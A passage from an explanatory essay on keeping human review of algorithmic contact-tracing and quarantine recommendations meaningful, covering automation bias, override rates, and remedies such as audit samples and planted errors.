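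Under a better rule, the policy would hand a case to a person when information is missing or contradictory, when several separately trained networks disagree about it, or when the contact objects. ARMMAN's programme has a simple version of the last condition. A woman can ring a number and hang up, and a health worker calls her back whether or not she is on the list. In the first trial, there were fewer than a tenth as many of these requests as calls started by ARMMAN. A quarantined person has a much stronger motive to object, so a health agency would need more staff to answer the phone.

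Tracers would have to know what the program does not pass on. Otherwise they may assume that it has checked everyone else carefully. If they see only unusual cases, they may also forget what an ordinary case looks like, which they would need to know if the program failed.

### When review becomes a formality

The most serious objection to approval and override is that the person may start approving recommendations without reviewing them. If the tracer had half an hour for her 40 recommendations instead of two hours, she would have 45 seconds for each, the same limit as in the experiment where nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong advice. Automation bias could make her even less watchful. The agency could say that a person approved every test, and she would take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching.

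A low override rate does not prove that this has happened. The Thai expert committee rejected fewer than 2 in 100 candidate plans, but some of those rejections were probably harmful. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since tracers could meet it by changing recommendations at random.

Agencies could try several remedies, although each has weaknesses and would need testing with working tracers:

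- **Time limits.** The program could block the approve button for 20 seconds, which adds about 13 minutes to a list of 40. This guarantees that time passes, but not that anyone reads the record. A limit on how many cases one person reviews in a shift would probably help more, if the agency has the staff.
- **Required reasons.** If an override needs a written reason and an approval needs one tap, the form itself encourages approval. The agency could ask for a reason for a few randomly chosen approvals as well. Tracers who have to name the fact that persuaded them at least have to open the record.
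- **Audit samples.** A second tracer could decide five of the 40 cases without seeing the program's recommendation or the first tracer's decision. If the two tracers often disagree, the outcome depends on who is on duty, and the agency should find out why before it blames the network.
- **Planted errors.** A supervisor could add an occasional false recommendation and remove it before anyone acts on it. A careful reviewer who catches four errors in five would miss five in a row only about three times in 10,000. Five misses in a row would therefore be strong evidence that the tracer, or more likely the workload, had turned the review into a formality.

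If the audits keep failing and the agency can't provide more time, it should stop describing the tracer as the decision-maker. Greece let Eva allocate border tests without asking nurses to approve them, and officials were accountable for the system. An agency could let its policy allocate tests for contacts in the same way, leaving tracers free to make phone calls, where they learn information the network doesn't have. Quarantine is harder to automate because European law may treat each order as an automated decision.
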